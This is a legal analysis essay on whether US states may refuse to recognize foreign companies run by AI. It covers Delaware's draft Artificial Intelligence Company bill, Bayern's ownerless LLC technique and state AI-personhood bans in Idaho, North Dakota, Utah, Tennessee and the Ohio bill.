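# Can a State Refuse to Recognize a Foreign Company Controlled by AI?

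## The question and the legal ideas it depends on

Recognizing a foreign company means treating a company formed in one place as a legal person in another. This falls under the conflict of laws, the body of rules for cases that involve more than one legal system. Foreign companies are usually recognized, and the question seldom comes up. For example, a Delaware company can own an office in Texas, sue a customer in Ohio and borrow from a bank in London. A great deal of business depends on this recognition. Nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered in Delaware, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*), and few of the large ones do much of their trade there.

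Artificial intelligence may test states' habit of recognizing companies formed elsewhere. A Delaware General Assembly draft bill of June 2026, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code*, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC, whose manager is an AI agent, meaning software that makes decisions and acts on them without routine human supervision. But Idaho enacted a law denying AI legal personhood in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*. More states may follow, since Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. If an AIC wants to buy land in Utah, or in a state with a stricter ban, can that state treat the company as though it did not exist?

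The answer matters because a ban that stops at the state line is easy to avoid. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, argued that states compete to sell company charters and companies can move easily between states, making it "virtually impossible" for any one government to regulate algorithmic control of companies. LoPucki considers this dangerous, arguing that companies with no human controller would have their greatest advantage in crime. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, start from a similar premise but favor the opposite policy. They expect prohibition to fail and the activity to move offshore, so they would rather charter and supervise it. They are not neutral, since Nay heads Norm Ai, the company leading the project with the state, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. Taxes and fees on companies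 supply about a third of Delaware's revenue, and according to Spotlight Delaware, a local news outlet, Patibanda-Sanchez told a June meeting that a new type of entity would help the state's finances. Both arguments largely assume that a permissive state's companies can operate everywhere else. If other states may refuse to recognize those companies, bans are harder to escape than either side supposes.

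### Legal persons and the software that directs them

A legal person is anything that the law treats as able to hold rights and owe duties in its own name. It can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Human beings are legal persons automatically, while a company becomes one under a statute when somebody files the required papers. The Delaware General Assembly draft, for instance, would make an AIC "an entity distinct from the AIC's member". "Member" is the term for the owner of a limited liability company (LLC) or an AIC. A shell company with no staff and one bank account is a legal person, because legal personhood does not depend on consciousness or moral worth. Several of the American bills nevertheless deal with all three together.

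A company acts through whoever its governing documents put in charge. When a human manager signs the deed to a warehouse on the company's behalf, the company owns the warehouse. The manager cannot leave it to a child in a will, and the manager's creditors cannot seize it. The company would still own the warehouse if software replaced the manager, and the software would itself be something that somebody owns or licenses. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* (Rhee, 2024) describes today's arrangement as inserting AI "as property within the legal boundary of a firm", and contrasts it with a possible future in which the law makes the AI a person in its own right. A law under which AI cannot own property is therefore, strictly speaking, compatible with a company owning a warehouse while an AI manages the company.

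A legislature could reasonably find that formal answer inadequate. An algorithm in control of a company can exercise the company's rights, which in LoPucki's view makes them "effectively rights of the algorithm". LoPucki credits the law professor Shawn Bayern with showing in 2014 that anyone can give an algorithm such rights by putting it in charge of an LLC. If the software decides what the company buys, how it uses the purchase and when it sells, the software's lack of title may matter little in practice. Much of the disagreement is about whether a given ban concerns title or control. A ban on title does not cover an AI-managed company, because the AI has no title. If the ban is on control, it does cover the company, but the state must then show that it may apply the ban to a company that another state created.

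### Four questions that look like one

A company's home state is the state or country under whose law it was formed. Its host state is any other state or country where it does business, owns property or is in court. American statutes use "foreign" for a company from anywhere outside the state, so a Delaware company and a German company are both foreign in Idaho.

The question "Will the host state accept this company?" can mean four different things, and an argument that works for one may not work for another.

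Recognition, in the strict sense, is the host state's acceptance that a company formed elsewhere exists as a legal person. Refusing it is drastic because the company then cannot hold property or be a party to contracts under that state's law, and the people behind it may be liable for its debts.

**Whose law governs the company?** American states mostly let the law of a company's home state decide who may manage it, what its owner may take out of it, and whether the owner must pay its debts. (An owner's protection from those debts is the liability shield.) Under Counsel Stack's *Idaho Code § 30-21-501* (2026), the law of the place of formation governs a company's internal affairs and its owners' liability. Many of the host state's own laws, including its criminal law and workplace safety rules, still apply to a foreign company's operations there as they do to a local one's.

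**May it do business here?** Registration, also called foreign qualification, is the filing by which a foreign company gets permission to do local business. Delaware's rules show how much this differs from recognition. Under its *Limited Liability Company Act*, a foreign LLC must already exist before it can register, and must prove this with a certificate from its home jurisdiction. An LLC that does business in Delaware without registering cannot bring a lawsuit there until it has registered and paid what it owes. It faces a fine of $200 for each year or part of a year, and the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, can order it to stop. But its contracts remain valid, it may defend itself in court, and its members do not become liable for its debts merely because it failed to file.

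**May the company own a particular asset?** A state can accept that a company exists, register it, and still bar it from owning a particular kind of property. Many American states restrict who may own farmland, but the buyers they exclude are still legal persons.

The separation matters in Idaho, which bans AI personhood but has a fairly welcoming law on foreign companies. Idaho does not preclude a foreign entity from registering "because of any difference" between its home law and Idaho's. Under the next subsection, in the text that FindLaw publishes, registration does not authorize a foreign entity to exercise any power that the closest type of Idaho entity may not exercise. The Iowa Legislature's *Governing law* pairs the same two rules for corporations, so Idaho is not unique. Read naturally, the Idaho provisions would not let an official refuse to register an AIC simply because Delaware's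 company law differs, but they would limit the AIC to the powers of the closest type of Idaho entity, probably an LLC. Those powers include buying a warehouse, for example. The wording is much less clear on whether having an AI manager is itself a "power", and one that an Idaho LLC lacks.

### Three kinds of AI control

"Run by AI" covers arrangements that a court would have reason to treat differently.

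An *AI-managed company* has a human or corporate owner, but an AI system makes its business decisions. The AIC is the clearest example. The company's daily work may look ordinary. Quinn reports that an AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices and hires the employees at Andon Market, a San Francisco shop launched in April 2026 as an experiment. The owner can keep considerable power. Under the Delaware General Assembly draft, the member may change the AI agent's structure and abilities, and may dissolve the company at will.

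An *ownerless company* has no owner, and its governing agreement binds it to follow an AI system's decisions. Nobody has an owner's right to overrule the system, sell the business or close it. Such a company would need a legal form other than the AIC, because the Delaware draft would require an AIC to dissolve if it has no member.

In a *nominee-run company*, the official managers are human, but they carry out an AI system's decisions. (A nominee holds a position in name on behalf of another.) Such a company differs in degree from an ordinary company that uses AI. A manager who reads the system's advice and sometimes rejects it is managing, while one who signs whatever the system produces is a nominee. Many managers presumably fall somewhere in between.

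The three differ greatly in how easily a host state could identify them. LoPucki argues that governments, particularly American ones, cannot determine who controls the companies they charter. A nominee-run company would exploit that weakness, since its filings look like any other company's. An AIC would have to include "AIC" or the full phrase in its name and state in its founding certificate that an AI agent manages it. A ban would therefore be easiest to enforce against the companies that had been most open about being run by AI.

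### An example company

Suppose Delaware enacts the General Assembly draft as it stands. Two people own Larkspur Holdings LLC, an ordinary Delaware LLC. Larkspur Holdings forms Larkspur AIC, pays in the cash the law requires, and becomes its sole member. An AI agent manages the new company, whose stated purpose is to store used restaurant equipment and resell it to businesses. All its customers are businesses because the draft allows an AIC to test its product only with other entities, and the draft's definition of "entity" leaves out individuals.

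The agent finds a suitable warehouse in another American state and agrees a price with the seller, a local company. Larkspur Holdings could avoid most of the trouble by buying the building itself, but its owners prefer that Larkspur AIC take title and run the business, so that if the venture fails the debts stay with the AIC. Under the host state's statute, however, AI is not a legal person and may not own property or manage a company. This ban is stricter than one that only denies AI personhood, and the example uses it because it is the hardest case for recognition.

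The example also assumes that Larkspur AIC has whatever permission Delaware requires for the purchase and the trade. If Delaware's own law confined the AIC to Delaware, the host state could turn it away without conflicting with Delaware law. The draft sets up a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the state relaxes some of its rules, and describes the purpose as "limited access to the market in this State". It leaves operation elsewhere to agreements that Delaware's sandbox committee may make with other regulators, and a state with a ban is unlikely to sign one.

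Each of the four questions could then reach a court by its own route:

- The seller conveys the same warehouse to a second buyer, who argues that the first deed passed nothing because there was no buyer to receive it. That is a dispute about recognition.
- A truck driver hurt at the loading dock finds that Larkspur AIC cannot pay in full and sues Larkspur Holdings. The result depends on whose law governs the liability shield.
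- The host state's filing office rejects the company's application to do business, which raises only registration.
- The host state's attorney general accepts that the company exists but sues to undo the purchase, on the theory that an AI now owns land in substance. That concerns the asset.

In a second version of the case, the warehouse and the trade are the same, but the buyer is an ownerless company formed in a foreign country whose law tolerates one. Its governing agreement binds it to follow the AI system's decisions. The driver has no Larkspur Holdings to sue, and no investor loses a building if the host state refuses to recognize the company. The home state is also not in the same federal union as the host state, so the duties that the US Constitution imposes between American states do not protect the company's home law in the same way.

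No court has ruled on a company like either of these, and no AIC exists yet. Quinn reported on November 19, 2026 that the bill was still a draft that nobody had introduced, and Spotlight Delaware reported that it would probably be introduced in 2027. The bill may change before then. James Comer, chairman of the House Oversight Committee in the US Congress, wrote to Delaware's governor on October 26 asking for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Jenkins (2026), a commentator on corporate law, notes that Ann Lipton has questioned whether an AIC would give its owners the liability protection that the drafters intend. For now, a prediction about Larkspur AIC has to be based on rules that courts and legislatures made with human managers in mind.

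## How a company can lawfully come under AI control

A company that does not validly exist under its home state's law has little claim to recognition elsewhere. The AIC would have a statute written for it, but the ownerless company depends on a reading of existing LLC law that Bayern proposed in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) and that other scholars have disputed.

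### Bayern's ownerless LLC

Bayern's technique has four steps:

1. A founder files the formation papers for an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement, the contract that governs an LLC's internal workings. It commits the company to act as a specified algorithm determines.
3. The founder transfers to the company whatever it will need, such as money, computing contracts and rights in the software.
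4. The founder withdraws as a member, and nobody takes the founder's place.

An LLC can come under AI control through an operating agreement that obliges it to follow an algorithm's output. If the output is an instruction to buy a warehouse, the company buys the warehouse, perhaps through a lawyer it has hired. The company acts as the legal person. The software never becomes a member or manager, since LLC statutes generally reserve those positions for persons. This arrangement is possible because LLC law leaves management almost entirely to the operating agreement. A corporation would be poorly suited to it because Delaware, for example, requires every corporate director to be a human being.

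The fourth step is the doubtful one. Many states, including Idaho, North Dakota and Utah, have adopted some version of the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute. Under the model text, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern treats this as a default rule that the founder can override by writing into the operating agreement that the company will continue without members. The act's list of matters that an operating agreement may not change includes a court's power to dissolve a company for unlawful conduct, but not the 90-day rule.

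Delaware's LLC statute is harder to use this way. A Delaware LLC with no members dissolves unless, within 90 days or another period set in the LLC agreement, somebody joins it or the last member's personal representative agrees to continue it. A founder could set the period at 99 years, but a judge might well see that as an attempt to abolish the rule.

Bayern proposes a fallback that avoids any period without members. The founder forms two LLCs, makes each a member of the other, and then withdraws from both. Each company still has a member, as the statute requires, but no human owns either one.

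Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, rejected the claim that LLC law already offers AI systems this route. The critics' strongest argument concerns the purpose of the 90-day rule, which looks like a grace period for the heirs or creditors of a sole owner who has died. The current uniform act supports that view, since it lets holders of rights to the company's distributions admit a new member before the 90 days run out. The act also defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, so it would be odd for the agreement to operate forever without members. Bayern can answer that the act expressly binds the company itself to the agreement, whether or not the company has assented.

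Some critics rely less on the statute's text and expect courts to block such companies because they are too far from anything the law has known, or because the law exists to serve human beings. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, replied that these critics overestimate how easily anyone can challenge a business structure that satisfies the statute. A court would also have trouble distinguishing these companies from ordinary ones, which already follow formulas and standing instructions, some left by founders long dead. A judge who struck down one arrangement would have to explain why the others survive. Bayern added that the technique needs to work in only one jurisdiction, and that founders have other ways to reach nearly the same result.

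Bayern's argument is respectable as a reading of the uniform act, but weaker as a prediction of what courts would do, because a judge who disliked the result could plausibly read the act differently. Even if the argument failed in the home state, the company would not necessarily lose its warehouse at once. A dissolved LLC normally continues to exist while somebody winds up its affairs, so it could hold title until a court-appointed person sold the building. But a host state that wanted to refuse recognition could start with the home state's law, and might never need to rely on its own ban.

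### Human directors in English, German and Swiss law

*Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, Burri, Grant and colleagues, 2017) extended the inquiry to the United Kingdom, Germany and Switzerland, where founders face rules about who may direct a company as well as who must own it.

An English company must have at least one director who is a natural person. That director has a duty to exercise independent judgment, which seems to rule out signing whatever an AI system produces. But the duty has an exception for conduct authorized by the company's constitution, so a founder might write the algorithm's role into the constitution. The ownership rules are stricter because a subsidiary generally cannot be a member of its own holding company, which prevents two English companies from owning each other outright. A limited liability partnership is more flexible because its members can all be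 companies. If those members were American LLCs under an algorithm's control, no human would need to have a say in the partnership's decisions.

German law requires the managing director of a GmbH, the common form of private company, to be a natural person with full legal capacity. But the shareholders may give that director binding instructions, so a human in the post does not guarantee human judgment. Most German commentators think a GmbH cannot survive for long if it owns all its own shares. Swiss law also allows only natural persons to manage a GmbH, and it limits a company to owning a fraction of its own shares.

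German and Swiss foundations come closer to Bayern's model because they have no members. But humans run their governing bodies, and a public authority supervises most of these foundations. An AI system could advise the governing body or, in practice, direct it.

The likely European counterpart of Bayern's LLC is therefore a company run by a nominee. LoPucki concluded more broadly that algorithms could lawfully have exclusive control of most entity forms in most countries. One reason to take this seriously is that many countries let one company serve as a director of another, so an LLC put under an algorithm's control by Bayern's technique could be that director. The claim does not hold for entity forms that require a human director, unless control through an obedient nominee counts as exclusive.

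### The owner and the manager of a Delaware AIC

*Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law* (Gervais and Nay, 2023), an essay in *Science*, brought the idea of AI-run companies to readers outside company law. According to Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez's summary, the essay argued that several states' laws do not clearly prevent an AI agent from operating a company with no human in charge. Gervais and Nay preferred giving such systems a legal form to banning them, because a plaintiff can sue a company. Nay's current project, the AIC, departs from the ownerless model.

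An AIC has exactly one member, which the Delaware General Assembly draft defines as an individual or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or LLC. Individuals could not use the form during the trial, because the sandbox admits only entities organized under Delaware law. One AIC cannot own another, so two AICs could not own each other as Bayern's paired LLCs do. But the definition does not require a member LLC to have owners of its own, so an ownerless LLC, if Delaware law permits one, could apply to become the member of an AIC. The sandbox committee could refuse it, and the application would still need to name an individual as the point of contact.

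The member designates an AI agent as the manager. The draft extends the word "person" to include an AI agent, but only in references to the manager. This lets the software hold the office without giving it any right to own property or sue for itself. The draft thus openly makes software the company's manager in law, which Bayern's technique avoids. A host state's ban on AI managers would clearly cover an AIC, but it would be arguable whether the ban applied to Bayern's LLC.

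The member also keeps several powers that a human manager of an LLC would often have. Under the bill's text, only the member may bring a lawsuit in the AIC's name, though an AI agent could prepare the claim. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who was the bill's principal drafter, gave a broader account, telling Spotlight Delaware that AI agents could file and defend lawsuits. The member must also sign most of the AIC's official filings. If the AIC loses its AI agent, the member must run the business and designate a new agent within 30 days.

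Company law often depends on what a manager knew or intended, which is hard to prove when the manager is software. The draft therefore presumes that an AIC knows any fact that its agent holds or could derive from its training, and that the agent intends its acts and any consequences an ordinarily prudent individual could have foreseen. If Larkspur AIC's agent had data showing that a refrigerator was dangerous, the company would struggle to argue that nobody there knew. The draft places the fiduciary duties of loyalty and care on the member but not on the agent.

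### Capital and the liability shield

The member must fund the AIC at the start with cash or securities that the company can quickly turn into cash. The Secretary of State would set the minimum amount, which the draft does not specify. The company must then remain "adequately capitalized". Among other things, it must be able to pay its debts as they fall due, hold cash or near-cash equal to the minimum, and have assets that exceed its liabilities plus the minimum.

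The member must add money when the company is undercapitalized, and the AIC's creditors may enforce that obligation. Suppose the minimum is $100,000, Larkspur AIC has assets of $300,000, and the injured truck driver wins a judgment of $500,000. Read literally, the rule would require the company to have more than $600,000 in assets, so Larkspur Holdings would owe it more than $300,000. The driver could try to collect that sum as a creditor of the AIC.

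But the draft also provides that a member is not liable for the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" merely because it is the member. A court would have to reconcile the two provisions. If the duty to add capital prevailed, the owner of an AIC would have less protection than the owner of an ordinary LLC, who usually need not put in more money after a loss. That possibility partly supports Lipton's doubt that the shield would work as intended. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, has the opposite concern. According to TechSpot, he told the Financial Times that the shield looked excessively generous.

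Under the bill, under-capitalization does not by itself remove the shield. If the AIC was adequately capitalized when the harm occurred, a plaintiff cannot hold the member liable merely by arguing that the company was the member's instrument or agent. If it was under-capitalized, the plaintiff may make those arguments but still has to win them. The member is liable in two other cases, however well funded the company is. The first is if the member used the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law, where "willful" includes violations the person should have known about. The second is if the member let the company do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside the stated purpose. Larkspur Holdings would run that second risk if it let the agent start renting out apartments above the warehouse.

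### Disclosure, time limits and dissolution

Before dealing with another business, an AIC must disclose who its member is and how to contact it, its registration number, the liability shield, and the expected end date of the test. It must also explain that Delaware does not endorse the project, where to complain, and that the Court of Chancery will hear any dispute. The warehouse seller would get this information but the truck driver would not, because the draft requires disclosure only to entities that transact with the AIC. A host state could fairly object that residents who never chose to deal with the company would have the least warning.

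The sandbox would have to be implemented within six months of enactment and would close 30 months after implementation. Each participant would have 24 months to complete its test, and the act would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it. This short schedule is awkward for a company that owns land. The draft requires a plan for winding down the test, but it has no procedure for converting an AIC into an ordinary LLC. If Larkspur AIC still held the warehouse when the act expired, a court elsewhere might have to decide whether the owner named on the deed still existed, even if that court had no objection to AI.

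Delaware could also end the company early. The Secretary of State, or a designee, could order an AIC dissolved on reasonable grounds to believe that its member was breaking the rules, committing a crime, or acting against public policy or the interests of Delaware residents. The member could appeal only to the sandbox committee. The Court of Chancery could also dissolve an AIC at the request of a creditor, the Secretary of State or the attorney general if, for instance, the company lacked capital or its activities were unlawful. The draft does not specify whose law makes an activity unlawful. A creditor from a state with a ban might therefore ask a Delaware court to give the ban some effect, arguing that breaking the host state's law is enough.

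Another state's regulators would have trouble getting information. The draft exempts records submitted to the sandbox from Delaware's public-records law, which Quinn identifies as a central transparency concern. The draft lets officials share the records with Delaware agencies, federal agencies and foreign countries' regulators, but does not list the regulators of other American states. Those states could obtain records through a grand jury subpoena or in a case their law enforcement agencies had brought. A state attorney general might therefore have to sue before getting the records needed to decide whether a lawsuit was justified.

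### The bill's progress and the inquiry in Congress

The project began with a joint resolution that Governor Matt Meyer signed in July 2025. According to Delaware News' *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (2025), the state's AI Commission was to prepare legislation by January 2026. In April 2026, the investor Mark Cuban posted that a state should let anyone form a company using an AI agent and a digital currency, and Meyer answered "On it!", according to Spotlight Delaware. The surviving draft is dated June 2, 2026.

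Because the bill would impose a tax, Delaware's constitution requires three-fifths of the members of each house to approve it, which means 25 of 41 representatives and 13 of 21 senators. The project has had supporters in both parties, and the Republican whips of both chambers praised the 2025 resolution. But they were endorsing the general idea of a supervised AI trial, a year before anyone published the AIC's liability rules.

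James Comer, a Kentucky Republican, announced a House Oversight Committee investigation of the initiative under a headline about its "Potential for Harm" and "Lack of Transparency", according to Targeted News Service. In a letter, Comer asked for safety assessments and details of industry involvement, and warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives, TechSpot reported. Meyer's office responded that it was reviewing the letter. Congress could forbid AICs everywhere or require every state to accept them, and neither Delaware nor a host state could override such a statute.

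### Blockchain organizations in Wyoming and the Marshall Islands

Some jurisdictions already charter companies that govern themselves through software. A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a group whose members make decisions and move money through smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and carry out their terms automatically. In 2021, Wyoming passed a law that let a DAO become an LLC. As first enacted, the law let a DAO's founding papers provide for management by algorithm. The smart contracts had to be updatable, and a DAO that took no action for a year would dissolve. The Marshall Islands enacted a DAO statute in 2022 that offered an LLC form to organizations whose members may live anywhere.

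A typical smart contract applies rules people fixed in advance, such as releasing a payment once enough members have voted for it, while an AI agent chooses actions that nobody listed beforehand. Quinn therefore regards Delaware's proposal as distinct from the blockchain laws, although a DAO's members could presumably connect an AI agent to their contracts and let it make the proposals. DAOs also ordinarily have members, often many, so those laws do not settle whether an LLC can continue with none.

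A state may allow software a role in company governance and still deny that software is a person. Utah passed a statute on decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) in 2023, a year before it banned AI personhood. Because the legislature has provided for some companies that rely on code for their decisions, a Utah court could not easily hold that all such companies offend the state's policy.

### Whether charter competition will spread AI-run companies

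LoPucki's argument about competition for charters also implies that permissive company laws will spread. A state earns fees from each company it forms, while much of the harm the company does may fall on people elsewhere. If a state banned algorithmic control, it would lose those fees, and companies controlled by algorithms would still do business there under another state's charter. Each state therefore has a reason to permit algorithmic control.

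Delaware's conduct partly fits this account. Its Secretary of State has welcomed the prospect of new revenue and wants to move the AIC from the sandbox into permanent law if the trial goes well. But the immediate revenue would be small. At an annual tax of $1,000 each, a thousand AICs would bring in $1 million, while Delaware already collects more than $2 billion from companies each year. The state could lose far more than it gains if the experiment damages confidence in its ordinary charters.

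Scholars of corporate law have also questioned whether states compete as hard as LoPucki's argument requires. Kahan and Kamar (2002), in *The Myth of State Competition in Corporate Law*, argued that states other than Delaware gain little from chartering public companies and make few serious efforts to attract them. Roe (2003), in *Delaware's Competition*, argued that the main pressure on Delaware comes from Congress, which can replace state company law. Both papers concern ordinary corporations, but small LLCs are a different market, and Wyoming has clearly sought their business. Still, Comer's letter is the kind of federal pressure Roe described, and it arrived before Delaware's legislature had received a bill.

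Ownerless companies may be limited more by demand than by supply. Chartering states compete for founders and investors, who mostly want to keep the profits, but Bayern's technique requires the founder to give the company away. It might appeal to someone who wants to endow a project that no heir can redirect, or to a criminal who wants no traceable connection to the proceeds, the case that worries LoPucki. Most businesses would have more use for something like the AIC, in which software manages the company and an owner can still collect the profits. If competition among states spreads AI-run companies, most of them will probably have owners, so a host state enforcing a ban will usually have somebody to pursue.

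## What the bans say and how they could identify AI control

By December 2026, four American states had enacted laws against AI personhood: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. None of these laws mentions who may manage a company, and none would clearly stop Larkspur AIC from buying its warehouse. The stricter ban in the Larkspur example is closer to a bill an Ohio legislator introduced in 2025. To cover every company under AI control, a state would need a broader ban than the Ohio bill and a way to prove how a company actually makes its decisions.

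### The enacted laws

Idaho's law began mainly as a response to campaigns for the rights of animals and nature. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) traces its history through the committee hearings, where the sponsor, Representative Tammy Nichols, said the agriculture industry had raised the issue. Nichols also told a story about an ape that another country had made a legal person, and that came to Florida on the understanding that its status "would follow it into our country". Liebman counts this among several examples that misdescribed the law, but the story still concerned recognition, which is whether one jurisdiction must accept a legal status that another has conferred.

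Under the Idaho statute, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements" "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho". Nichols's first version covered all animals and inanimate objects, which might have included human beings and corporations. A replacement bill added the word "nonhuman" and a saving clause, under which the ban does not revoke the status of any business entity "recognized by the laws of the state of Idaho" before July 1, 2022. *Idaho Legislation*, by Blomquist, Long and Gladd, reproduces the clause.

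The date could apply to individual companies or to kinds of entity, such as corporations and LLCs. The first reading would leave out every company formed since then, including ordinary Idaho LLCs, so a court would more sensibly choose the second. The clause probably would not protect the AIC on either reading, because the AIC did not exist as a kind of entity in 2022. But the AIC needs protection only if the ban covers it. A challenger would have to persuade the court that Larkspur AIC is itself "artificial intelligence" or an "inanimate object", when in law it is a company that uses software. The word "granted" is another obstacle, because Delaware would have granted the AIC's personhood and Idaho would only be accepting it.

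In a 2024 article that Liebman cites, Linda Halsey urged Idaho to repeal its ban on AI personhood, arguing that it conflicts with the personhood of "autonomous corporations" that operate through AI. On the reading above, the two conflict only if a court treats the company and its software as the same thing.

North Dakota's law defines "person" in a way that helps foreign companies. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* (2023) defines the term as an individual, an organization or a government body, and excludes artificial intelligence. The state's code, in the text that Counsel Stack publishes, defines "organization" to include a "foreign or domestic" corporation or limited liability company and "any legal or commercial entity". A Delaware AIC would therefore be a person under North Dakota's statutes unless the context required otherwise, but its AI agent would not.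 The Legislative Assembly's original text of the bill would also have denied personhood to corporations, except those the state already recognized.

Of the four laws, only Utah's expressly bans recognizing AI personhood. The Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) bars governmental entities from granting legal personhood to artificial intelligence or recognizing it as a legal person. The ban binds courts, the legislature, local lawmaking bodies, and any state or local agency that can make rules or decide cases. It does not bind private parties, so the seller of a Utah warehouse would not break this law by dealing with Larkspur AIC. The ban would apply most clearly to a foreign law that made an AI system itself a legal person. If such a system sued in Utah under its own name, the court would have to turn it away.

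Utah also defines legal personhood, as the "legal rights and obligations" of an individual or any other kind of person. This gives an opponent of the AIC a better argument than Idaho's text does. The opponent could argue that if software decides how a company uses its rights, a court that enforces those decisions is recognizing the software as the holder of those rights. LoPucki's view that the company's rights are effectively the algorithm's would support that reading. But the definition includes obligations as well as rights, and the AI agent has no debts and nobody can sue it. Larkspur AIC has both, so it is more natural to say that the court would be recognizing the company as the person.

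No Utah court has settled the point. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, challenged the statute under the state constitution in January 2025. According to Liebman, the trial court dismissed the case that May as nonjusticiable, meaning it was not a dispute a court could properly decide.

The sponsors of Tennessee's bill did have companies in mind. Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) cited the appointment of AI-powered robots as chief executives among the reasons for the bill. The original text also defined "life" and "natural person". On April 6, 2026, according to LegiList's *SB 837*, the Senate replaced that text with a single clarification that "person" in Tennessee's code does not include artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, computer hardware or any type of machine. FastDemocracy records that the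 measure became Public Chapter 781 that month. Tennessee's code already defined "person" to include a company, and the new law does not change that. The enacted text does not mention executives.

### The Ohio bill

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would deny AI systems personhood, void their appointment to company offices, and bar them from owning property. It would also determine who owns assets connected with an AI system and who pays for the harm it causes. Each part would affect a foreign company differently.

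The ban on management would affect an AIC most directly. An AI system could not serve as an "officer, director, manager, or similar role" in any corporation, partnership or other legal entity, and any such appointment would be void. The wording is not limited to Ohio companies. Whether Ohio could apply the ban to a Delaware company's choice of manager depends on the internal affairs doctrine. If it could, Larkspur AIC would have no valid manager in Ohio.

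But the company would still exist, and the Delaware draft already requires the member to run an AIC that has lost its agent. Larkspur Holdings could sign the deed itself or approve the deal the agent had negotiated, so the AI could keep choosing the warehouses. A ban on AI managers might therefore change little for an owner willing to do the paperwork.

The ban on ownership affects a foreign company less than it first appears to. Under the ban, AI systems could not be "legal entities capable of owning, controlling, or holding title to" property. In the warehouse deal, the company takes title, not the AI agent. The word "controlling" might extend the ban to a company run by AI, but the sentence denies a legal capacity to AI systems. It does not clearly forbid a company to let software manage its building.

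The effect of the next provision is harder to predict. It would attribute ownership of all assets "generated, managed, or otherwise associated with an AI system" to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating the system. Larkspur AIC operates the agent, Larkspur Holdings chose it, and a software company presumably built it. If the responsible person is the AIC, nothing changes. If it is Larkspur Holdings, that company's creditors might be able to seize the warehouse that the AIC's own creditors were relying on. Attribution to the developer would be absurd, since an AI company could end up owning its customers' property.

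The result would be even odder for an ownerless company, because the founder who deployed the algorithm and then gave the company away might get its assets back. A court could avoid these results by reading the provision narrowly, as a rule that assets must belong to a legal person when the only other candidate is the software. The warehouse would then stay with the company. The bill's very wide definition of AI is another reason to prefer the narrow reading. The definition covers any software that can simulate learning or problem solving, including by "rules-based logic", and many pension funds use such software to manage investments.

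The liability provisions might help the injured truck driver more than any ban would. Under the bill, the owner or user who directed or employed an AI system is responsible for the harm it causes. "Owner" includes any company that "controls, deploys, operates, or otherwise exercises authority" over the system. Under the Delaware draft, Larkspur Holdings could change the agent's structure and abilities, so it would probably count as an owner. The driver could then sue Larkspur Holdings for its own responsibility as the AI's owner, without arguing that it must pay the AIC's debts.

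The driver could also try to pierce the corporate veil by persuading a court to disregard the separation between a company and its owners. The Ohio bill would allow this if a parent exercised direct control over decisions about an AI system's deployment while trying to shield itself through layers of companies. Larkspur Holdings came close to that description when it formed the AIC so that the debts would stay there. But limiting losses is also an ordinary reason to form a subsidiary, and a court might require more.

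### Similar bills in other states

Representative Claggett introduced the Ohio bill on September 23, 2025 (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). It will lapse if the legislature does not pass it by the end of December 2026, when the two-year session closes. The Missouri House of Representatives' *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* has nearly the same bans on personhood, management and ownership. It dates from the 2025 session, and Missouri does not carry unfinished bills over to the next year.

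Oklahoma's HB 3546 passed the House and went to the Senate, and LegiPlex's *Oklahoma House Bill HB3546* records a committee referral on April 1, 2026. The last step in LegiList's *HB 3546* is the bill's placement on April 21 on general order, the list of bills awaiting floor debate. Oklahoma's regular session must end by late May, so a bill still on that list then would have to start again in 2027.

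In September, James (2026) reported in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that Kentucky Representative Adrielle Camuel plans legislation to stop AI from counting as a person or serving as a shield from criminal liability. Camuel is a Democrat, although the votes in Idaho and Utah split largely along party lines, with Republicans in favor. AI-run companies may gain opponents in both parties now that Delaware has made the idea concrete.

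### Four types of ban

The laws and bills above contain bans on AI personhood, AI ownership and AI management. None clearly contains a fourth type, a ban on AI control of companies. The table shows how each type would affect the three kinds of company, assuming that the host state may apply its ban to a company formed elsewhere.

| Type of ban | Examples | AI-managed company, such as an AIC | Ownerless company | Nominee-run company |
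|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is not a person | Idaho, North Dakota, Utah, Tennessee | No direct effect, because the company is the person | No direct effect | No direct effect |
| AI may not own property | Ohio and Missouri bills | The company keeps title, unless the attribution rule moves the assets | The company keeps title, unless the attribution rule returns the assets to the founder | The company probably keeps title |
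| AI may not manage a company | Ohio and Missouri bills | The AI's appointment is void, but the company survives | Unclear, because the AI may hold no office | No effect, because a human holds the office |
| AI may not control a company | None of the measures above | Depends on whether the owner's power to overrule the AI counts | Covered | Covered, if the state can prove the arrangement |

A foreign company is therefore fairly safe from the bans that states have enacted. In the four states with such laws, an official would need a more general rule, such as the public policy exception, to turn Larkspur AIC away, and could cite the AI statute only as evidence of the state's policy.

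### What a ban on control would have to define

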